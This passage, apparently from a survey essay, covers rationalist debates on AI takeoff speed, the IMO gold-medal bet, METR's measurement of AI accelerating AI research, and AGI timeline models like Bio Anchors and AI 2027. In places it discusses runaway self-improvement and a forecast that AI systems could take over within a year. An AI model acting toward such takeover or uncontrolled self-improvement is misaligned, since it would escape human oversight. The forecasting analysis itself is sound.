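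Hanson still held his view in 2023, when he wrote *AI Risk, Again*. He said the runaway scenario requires several unusual things to happen together. A system set to improve itself must find a method far better than any its makers know, and the method must keep working across a huge range of tasks. The makers must fail to notice in time, and the system's goals must change drastically along the way.

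Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted language models. These models get much of their ability from an enormous store of human knowledge, which fits Hanson's view, but they learn it by one fairly simple and general method, which fits Yudkowsky's.

### Two views that predicted the same decade

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, defined the dispute in terms that economic statistics could settle. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he said that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, and the world economy now grows at about 3%, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. It counts as slow because several years of extraordinary growth would come before the first year in which output doubles.

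Christiano mainly argued that inventors usually make something work badly before they make it work well. He expected someone to build an AI that could transform the economy in four years before anyone built one that could do it in one, and he expected investors to be investing heavily by then. Yudkowsky thought the last few pieces of a mind might matter far more than the earlier ones, and that regulation and habit might keep AI out of most of the economy until very late.

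In a written exchange among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky in late 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why it mattered that most innovations have small effects. He said that whether there is an efficient method for doing science at a human level is a fact about the physical world. His question is a good one for anyone who reasons from past cases. A defender of Christiano could answer that the history of invention is some evidence about whether people will find a weak version of the method first, even if it isn't evidence about whether the method exists.

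They had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were likelier in Christiano's world than in his own:

- the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the end of the world;
- someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model;
- fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year.

All of these would come late if they came at all. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly collect before 2045 unless the world was ending. The two views differed most about the last stretch before very powerful AI and much less about the next few years. Yudkowsky also thought the near future was hard to predict, so he spread his probability over many outcomes, few of which would have counted much against his view. Christiano remarked that world views are usually "modestly undermined" rather than falsified.

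### The Olympiad forecast

The one clear disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for school pupils. There was already a public challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal there. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano wrote in early 2022, gives both forecasts. Christiano saw less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold within its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years, and he set a rule in advance for which problem counted as hardest. It was problem 6 by default, but problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

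Yudkowsky and Christiano still had not forecast exactly the same thing. The original challenge required the system to be open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky disliked that condition and forecast whether "the technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano wrote on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* that he had been forecasting an AI built before the contest, and that he hoped both the bet and the market would use that condition.

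On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal score, as a commenter noted that day under the LessWrong post *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Google DeepMind did the same two days later. Each company's system solved five problems and scored 35 of the 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The IMO's own coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither system was open source, so the market would have resolved to no under the condition that Yudkowsky objected to.

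Both systems failed on problem 6, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule. A year earlier, a DeepMind system had solved problem 6, an algebra problem that nearly all the contestants failed to solve. But problem 3 that year was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest under the rule, and the system didn't solve it. The outcome Christiano had given a 4% chance therefore didn't happen, partly because of how his rule defined the hardest problem.

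He had said beforehand how much credit Yudkowsky should get. Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so a gold medal doubles the odds in favour of his view:

16% / 8% = 2, or one bit

A reader who started at even odds between the two views would now give Yudkowsky's view a 67% probability. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, and the probability of Christiano's view would have risen only from 50% to 52%. A bet on an unlikely event provides much stronger evidence if the event happens than if it doesn't.

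But the calculation treats 8% and 16% as consequences of two theories of AI, when each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most. If the theories, worked out carefully, would have implied 12% and 13%, the ratio would be 1.08, and the medal would barely favor one theory over the other. One commenter wanted an update of about 1.05, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change much. He had also listed things the bet wouldn't test. For example, few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so the result was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

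Christiano said a gold medal might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. The first change multiplies the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the one bit (a factor of 2) he was offering Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's forecast got a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's got 0.85 (lower is better), both far worse than a flat 50% forecast would have scored. One early trader on the market had bet its price down from 58% to 40%, and a commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have said more than 16%. After the result, another reader said they had lost track of what the original disagreement was. The medal is decent evidence that AI was moving faster than two well-informed people expected, but weak evidence about which of them understood takeoff.

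### Measuring the loop

Economists have since tried to measure what Yudkowsky could only guess at. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it to mean different things. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for a fully autonomous loop.

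In their model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of AI capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic progress)

Each number is a ratio of proportional changes, and progress accelerates on its own if their product is above one. For the first number, the economists use an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so developers need a third as much computation for the same result. Staff and computing power for experiments also roughly triple each year, so the ratio is about 1. For the third number, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Alexander cited against Pinker. It rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 2.7-fold.

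The second number then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher must make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff had reported that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since a time when the benefit wasn't clearly above zero. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, productivity rose about 9% per point, and multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6. To reach the threshold, the staff would have needed to become roughly nine times as productive.

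Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also worry about bottlenecks. AI might write experiments faster than a company can find the chips to run them, or get very good at optimising code without getting better at work that is harder to check. Their model mixes the two views, taking its mechanism from thinking about how AI research works and most of its numbers from the record of that research over the past few years.

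A feedback loop with a strength below one can still speed up progress a lot. Suppose each improvement helps researchers produce another half as large. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. Progress would be twice as fast as without the feedback, but it would still depend on a growing supply of people and chips. So "AI is accelerating AI research" and "an intelligence explosion has begun" are separate claims, and the evidence for the first is much better.

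### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reports that AI already does part of the work of building AI, and expects it to do more. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, describes how its staff went from copying snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write whole files, and discusses systems that might one day build their own successors. By the company's figures, its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a model can write a lot of code that nobody needed. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. Its April 2026 model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

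The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps with AI research, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from September 2026, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By the economists' rough figures, it would have to be less than twice as strong. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even when a task would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models finished it without help only 86% of the time. He estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas extrapolating from benchmarks gives about four hours. He admits that the tasks aren't the same, but a sixteenfold gap is still a good reason not to assume that benchmark results carry over to everyday work in a laboratory. He also notes that Anthropic's chart of its research showed AI collaborating on or leading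 more than 90% of tasks but completing none entirely alone.

Naam has also questioned whether companies could make up for this by running many agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that many agents working in parallel finish more problems sooner, but that on the hardest problems each extra agent helps less than the one before.

In November METR published the most detailed outside study so far, after its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for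 about 80% of the acceleration. People still directed the work, mostly using the models as assistants.

The estimate has problems, many of which METR raised itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. Staff guessed in informal polls that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. That is above the ninefold gain in the earlier calculation, but the figure doesn't belong in the formula because the model's score has risen too, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and a person who works faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

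An acceleration can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence by April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a further objection from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that although progress has sped up, each unit of it costs more than the last. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

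On this evidence, AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic substantially, perhaps nearly doubling its pace. This weakens Naam's case that nothing unusual was happening to the pace, but leaves open his main claim, that the loop can't yet sustain itself. A speedup of this size also falls far short of a transformation in "weeks or hours". Hanson's premise about leaks now looks weaker, since the fastest progress METR found was in models that Anthropic hadn't released. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. He evidently thinks that rivals could copy the methods if they knew them, as Hanson would expect, and that secrecy can at least delay them.

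Christiano now expects very rapid progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he said in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. If that happened, world output would not have time for the four-year doubling that his definition of a slow takeoff requires, so the takeoff would count as fast. Progress up to that point would still look much like what he described in 2018, with investors funding a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last.

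## How do they estimate when general AI will arrive, and how have the estimates fared?

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs to know how fast something is growing and how high it has to get. Rationalists call the result a timeline, a probability distribution over when AGI or a similar milestone might arrive. They have argued most about two models. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) starts from computing power, and *AI 2027* (2025) starts from the length of the tasks AI systems can finish. In both, the level AI has to reach was largely a guess, but the worst mistake in Bio Anchors was in its estimate of growth.

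### A date from the size of the brain

Cotra, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The most advanced model of 2020, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. She asked how many FLOP a transformative model would take if developers had to use the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took her guesses from biology and gave each one a weight:

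- A human lifetime (5%). If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person needs about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to grow up and learn a profession, the total before any adjustments is 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Evolution (10%). This counts everything that the nervous systems of all animals have computed since the first ones appeared, or roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- The genome (10%). A network might need only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is far fewer than the brain has connections.
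- A brain-sized neural network (65%). Cotra estimated how much training a network would need if it did as much computation per second as a brain. She split this guess into three versions (20%, 30% and 15%), because a network that finds out within seconds how well it has done needs much less computation than one that has to wait for hours or months.

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

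The other half of the calculation is what developers can afford in a given year:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra projected all three terms forward to find the year their product would pass each requirement. Her weighted answer had a median in the early 2050s. The lowest and highest requirements are 17 powers of ten apart, but a quantity that grows tenfold every year would cover that distance in 17 years. So a very uncertain requirement can still give a usable range of dates if growth is fast.

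Yudkowsky thought the comparison with the brain carried no information about dates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, from December 2021, he argued that a brain and an AI use operations so differently that the number one needs doesn't indicate how many the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected the requirement to keep falling as researchers learned more, and AGI to come from methods that Cotra's calculation didn't describe. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and predicted machines with human-level computing power by about 2010. Yudkowsky also noted that forecasters tend to put AI thirty years away regardless of when they are writing, a pattern he credited to the writer Charles Platt and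 one that Cotra's median fitted well.

Alexander reviewed the dispute in early 2022, in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*. He thought the anchors had some value because human inventions often come within a few powers of ten of nature's efficiency at the same job, and because adding compute had reliably produced better AI. He concluded that the report should change his mind at least slightly. His point about compute is a fair answer to the point about watts, since researchers already had curves relating operations to performance but had nothing similar for the brain's power use.

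### The number Cotra had studied least

Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible, and he put most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Yet he thought Cotra's premises had held up very well, because progress had come from compute and companies had built enormous data centres to supply it.

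To find the error, he used a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox had checked a later version of the model, in which the researcher Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson both came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but they left out that companies would also run training for longer. Their big mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Crox used a figure from Epoch AI of about 200%. By Epoch's numbers, compute grows 3.6-fold a year and each unit becomes 3.0 times as effective, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold.

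Suppose that AGI needs 10³³ FLOP by the methods of 2020, which is ten powers of ten more than GPT-3 took. The wait is then

years = 10 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the wait is 9.7 years, so AGI would arrive around 2030. If algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year, effective compute grows 3.6 × 1.3 ≈ 4.7-fold, and the wait is about 15 years. That five-year difference explains only part of the forecast's error. Algorithmic progress matters more when compute grows slowly, because it then accounts for more of the growth in effective compute. If compute only doubled each year, the wait would be about 13 years with the faster algorithmic progress and 24 with the slower.

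Cotra had based her figure mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 researchers needed 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered the figure to about 1.3 because she thought progress towards a transformative model would be slower, since nobody could yet test one and researchers improve fastest at what they can measure. According to Alexander, later research showed that the apparent speed can vary tenfold depending on the task, and that it is fastest on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet used up the easy improvements, whereas matching AlexNet had become an easy task. In the example above, Cotra's adjustment makes the forecast about two years later, and her choice of evidence makes it about three years later.

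She had warned in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other main components, and that many readers would want to change her assumptions.

Alexander also says that the anchors match how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. This is an impression, and nobody can check the anchors properly until someone builds AGI and counts the FLOP, so Yudkowsky may still be right to doubt the brain comparison. He was right that better methods would cut the requirement quickly, though he offered no rate that Cotra could have used instead. His thirty-year pattern has held up less well. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, only 18 years away, and most forecasters in the community have since picked much closer dates.

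### Doublings that get shorter

*AI 2027* extrapolated the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. METR measures it by giving AI systems software tasks and comparing their results with those human times. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled a little less than twice a year.

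*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns this and other trends into a month-by-month story. In it, AI systems automate coding in early 2027, then take over AI research, and are far beyond human ability by the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which the leading developers slow down and one in which they race. A supplement, written mainly by Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, explains the 2027 date. It estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of a leading company's best engineers faster and more cheaply.

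The supplement gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland's argument was that the extra skill needed for each doubling shrinks. A person who can handle a one-year project can probably handle a two-year one, and people have no obvious maximum length of task, so an AI that matched them wouldn't have one either. If the first doubling takes six months, then n doublings take

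6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Going from a horizon of one hour to one working year, or about 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings. If every doubling takes six months, that is five and a half years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it is about three years and five months. In that second case, the total time never exceeds five years, however many doublings there are, so the horizon is infinite after five years.

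The computational physicist who blogs as titotal made this the main target of a long critique of the model in June 2025. On such a curve, the date of the explosion depends very little on how good AI is now. If today's systems in the example could only manage tasks of one second instead of one hour, they would reach tasks that take a working year six years later with steady doublings, but only about 13 months later with shrinking ones. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly, and that the team had offered little evidence for choosing it.

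Lifland accepted several of titotal's criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the idea behind the curve. It isn't absurd for a horizon to become infinite if this only means that a task's length is no longer an obstacle. But nobody had measured the 10% by which each doubling was assumed to be shorter than the last. If the figure is 5%, the horizon reaches a working year after 52 months, and if it is 15%, after 33. A forecaster can therefore move the date by a year and a half without contradicting any measurement.

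The supplement relied on judgement again at the end of the curve. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly easy to score, while an engineer's job includes enormous codebases and poorly specified goals. The forecasters listed these gaps and guessed how long AI would take to close each one. The company FutureSearch helped write the forecast. According to FutureSearch (2025), its own forecasters used the same data as the others but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive.

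The team has since acknowledged this weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the time-horizon method serviceable but said it had "huge weaknesses". They don't know what time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend upwards.

### Later, then earlier again

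The title *AI 2027* led many readers to think that its authors expected AGI in 2027. On episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In a note added in November 2025, the team said that by publication 2027 was their most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year can be much earlier than her median. For example, she might give 5% to the years before 2027, 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030, and less to each later year. Her most likely year would be 2027, but her median would be the end of 2030, and she would think there was an 80% chance that 2027 would end without AGI.

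The note appeared after Kokotajlo said publicly that things were going more slowly than in the scenario. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario a work of fiction, was delighted. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, and complained that American policy had been following a fantasy.

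That December, the team replaced its model with the one in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main milestone is an "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before that point. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following a report in *The Guardian*, gave the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

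Early in 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That was much closer than critics who called the scenario fiction might have expected. The scenario puts the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028.

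In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One of the changes, based on judgement, shortened the horizon that a system would need from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months it makes the date about six months earlier without any new measurement. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After going through his numbers more carefully, he decided he was close to Lifland, and admitted that his views weren't very stable.

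Cotra, who now works at METR, also underestimated the pace of progress. In January she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few tasks that long, and the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

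By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred a new method. They estimated how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it, subtracted one, and extrapolated the remainder. They subtracted one because a speed-up of one means no help. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast and the remainder doubles every six months, the speed-up reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after a year and a half. Their dates hardly changed, but they said they were somewhat more confident in them.

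These reversals are compatible with good forecasting. A forecaster who knows that her next update will bring her date forward should bring it forward today, so a good forecaster's changes should be hard to predict and go in both directions. The size of the changes is more worrying. A group that had focused on the question for years moved its dates by several years in one direction and then back, and some of the movement came from revising guesses.

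### The November update

In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The team defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for the same milestone was around 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that the milestone would probably be reached in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

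Their biggest single reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which had come out five days earlier. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, as METR estimated, then AI alone has multiplied the pace by

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

By their estimate, this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the original scenario. The team had lowered its estimate of that speed-up in December 2025, when it moved its dates later. Even in Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

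The team then made new forecasts in half a dozen ways. Extending the recent rate of progress linearly put the arrival of a superhuman researcher between July and September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research was automated gave late 2027. The earliest median, February 2027, came from running their existing model and keeping only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The date moved later when they also required the factor to be only 1.2 in May. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on METR's estimate or on self-reports from Anthropic's staff and managers.

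Filtering the simulations also treats METR's estimate as if it were exact. Suppose Ana trusts the August model and starts with a 4% chance that the true speed-up is at least 1.7. She thinks METR would report a figure this high 70% of the time if that were so, and 15% of the time if the true figure were lower. After reading the report, she should believe it with a probability of

(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 16%

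The filter effectively sets this to 100%. Lifland and colleagues could answer that Ana shouldn't trust the August model, and they list several possible flaws in it. But then the February date comes from the runs the filter kept from a model they themselves think is wrong.

METR's estimate is also quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. With 1.4 in the formula above, AI's share of the speed-up drops from 1.7 to about 1.3. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was open to more than one interpretation, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers both remained very unsure about it.

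The best reply to the November forecast came from Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in Anthropic's compute for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips. A model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, this alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

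He also doubts what the staff say about their own productivity. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli works out that this implies researchers are about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is only 10–12% faster.

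The OpenAI answers are better evidence than Slack polls, because a question about losing 40% of one's colleagues is harder to answer casually. But they come from a different company, and they leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects (1.24 × 1.12) gives about 1.4, well below METR's central estimate of 1.9. He thinks the true effect of AI on researchers was higher than 12%, but not by a lot. Either he is still underestimating it or METR's figure is too high. METR also got 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

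Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz was less surprised by the report than most, and wondered why people had needed METR to tell them what the companies were already saying. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

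A date in 2027 is therefore plausible, and the case for it is much stronger than it was a year ago. But considering it the most likely outcome requires trusting the upper half of one company's wide range of estimates.

### Why the dates still differ by decades

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The panel's date for AGI is much later than those of most rationalists. The survey also used a more demanding definition of AGI than Scott Alexander, who gave his own dates in June in the Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*.

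| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
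| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

The institute's median applies only if AGI arrives this century, so its experts in effect give about a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050. They were also forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after someone builds it.

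Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, argues that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She had defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. A much earlier milestone is when AI systems could make any progress at all without people. The superhuman researcher milestone in the table compares AI working alone with people working alone, so a company could reach it while people and AI together still did much better than either alone.

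Alexander also distinguishes between what AI could do and what it will actually be used for. He thinks there is a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them. He expects AI to be quicker, partly because it can help companies install it, but he also expects regulation to slow it down. His forecasts could therefore put the transformation of office work in the 2030s or the 2040s, depending on which of his numbers a reader uses.

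A bigger disagreement is about what happens after AI automates AI research. Lifland and colleagues treat AI that outperforms human experts across fields as the next milestone on the same path. Tadepalli says this is what people with long timelines dispute, because progress in other fields may depend on data that an AI can't get by writing code. METR studied only AI research, so someone could accept all the figures in its report and still expect AGI in the 2040s. Others doubt that language models can reach AGI at all.

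People also disagree about which measurements to extrapolate. Naam, who had already criticized benchmarks, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between them and real work is widening. He says the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. Forecasters who extrapolated the OpenAI trend would get much later dates. But Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

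So far, forecasters with earlier dates have been more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd says that anyone who took what the leaders predicted for the next six months, and expected it in six to 18 months instead, would have done well. These results are a good reason to discount the later dates somewhat. They are weaker evidence about AGI itself, because a forecaster can underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and still be right that the last few abilities will take decades.

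Alexander puts a quarter of his probability on dates after 2045. He says this partly reflects "residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything", and partly gives weight to the outside view and to the smart people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology. He also names specific obstacles, such as a worldwide compute shortage from about 2028 and the difficulty of building models that keep learning on the job. For the rest, he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, favoring Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. His June forecast is therefore not an independent check on theirs. Lifland has since moved his median forward by about three years.

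## What rules do they follow when they disagree?

Lifland and Kokotajlo work on the same forecasts from the same evidence and know each other's dates, yet in August their medians for a superhuman AI researcher were still a year or more apart. According to a theorem that rationalists often cite, two perfect reasoners who started from the same assumptions could not keep disagreeing once they knew each other's estimates, though real people often do. Most of the community's rules for disagreeing are meant to bring people a little closer to how perfect reasoners would behave, but members disagree about whether that includes good manners.

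### Why perfect reasoners would agree

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts with, before getting any evidence of their own. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The theorem also requires both people to be "genuine Bayesians", in the words of the LessWrong Wiki's *Aumann's agreement theorem*, meaning that they apply Bayes's theorem without mistakes.

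Suppose Ana and Ben have a bent coin and treat every possible bias as equally likely. Someone who has seen h heads in n tosses should then expect heads on the next toss with a probability of

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Ana and Ben each toss the coin once in secret. Ana gets heads and says 2/3, and Ben gets tails and says 1/3. When they hear each other's numbers, each can work out what the other saw. One head in two tosses gives 2/4, so both move to 1/2, although neither has said how their toss landed.

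An estimate doesn't always reveal the evidence behind it. Ana would also have said 2/3 if she had got three heads in four tosses, and Ben would also have said 1/3 if he had got one head in four. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, Ana can't tell whether Ben's figure rests on one toss or many, and she may reasonably lean towards her own. But each revised number gives the other person new information. Aumann's result implies that they will keep exchanging numbers until the numbers match.

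The short proof starts with the set of all situations that common knowledge doesn't rule out. Ana may be able to tell some of these situations apart, but she must give the event the same probability, q₁, in all of them, or her probability wouldn't be common knowledge. Her average over the whole set is therefore also q₁. By the same reasoning, Ben's average is q₂. But they have the same prior, so the event has only one probability over the whole set, and q₁ must equal q₂.

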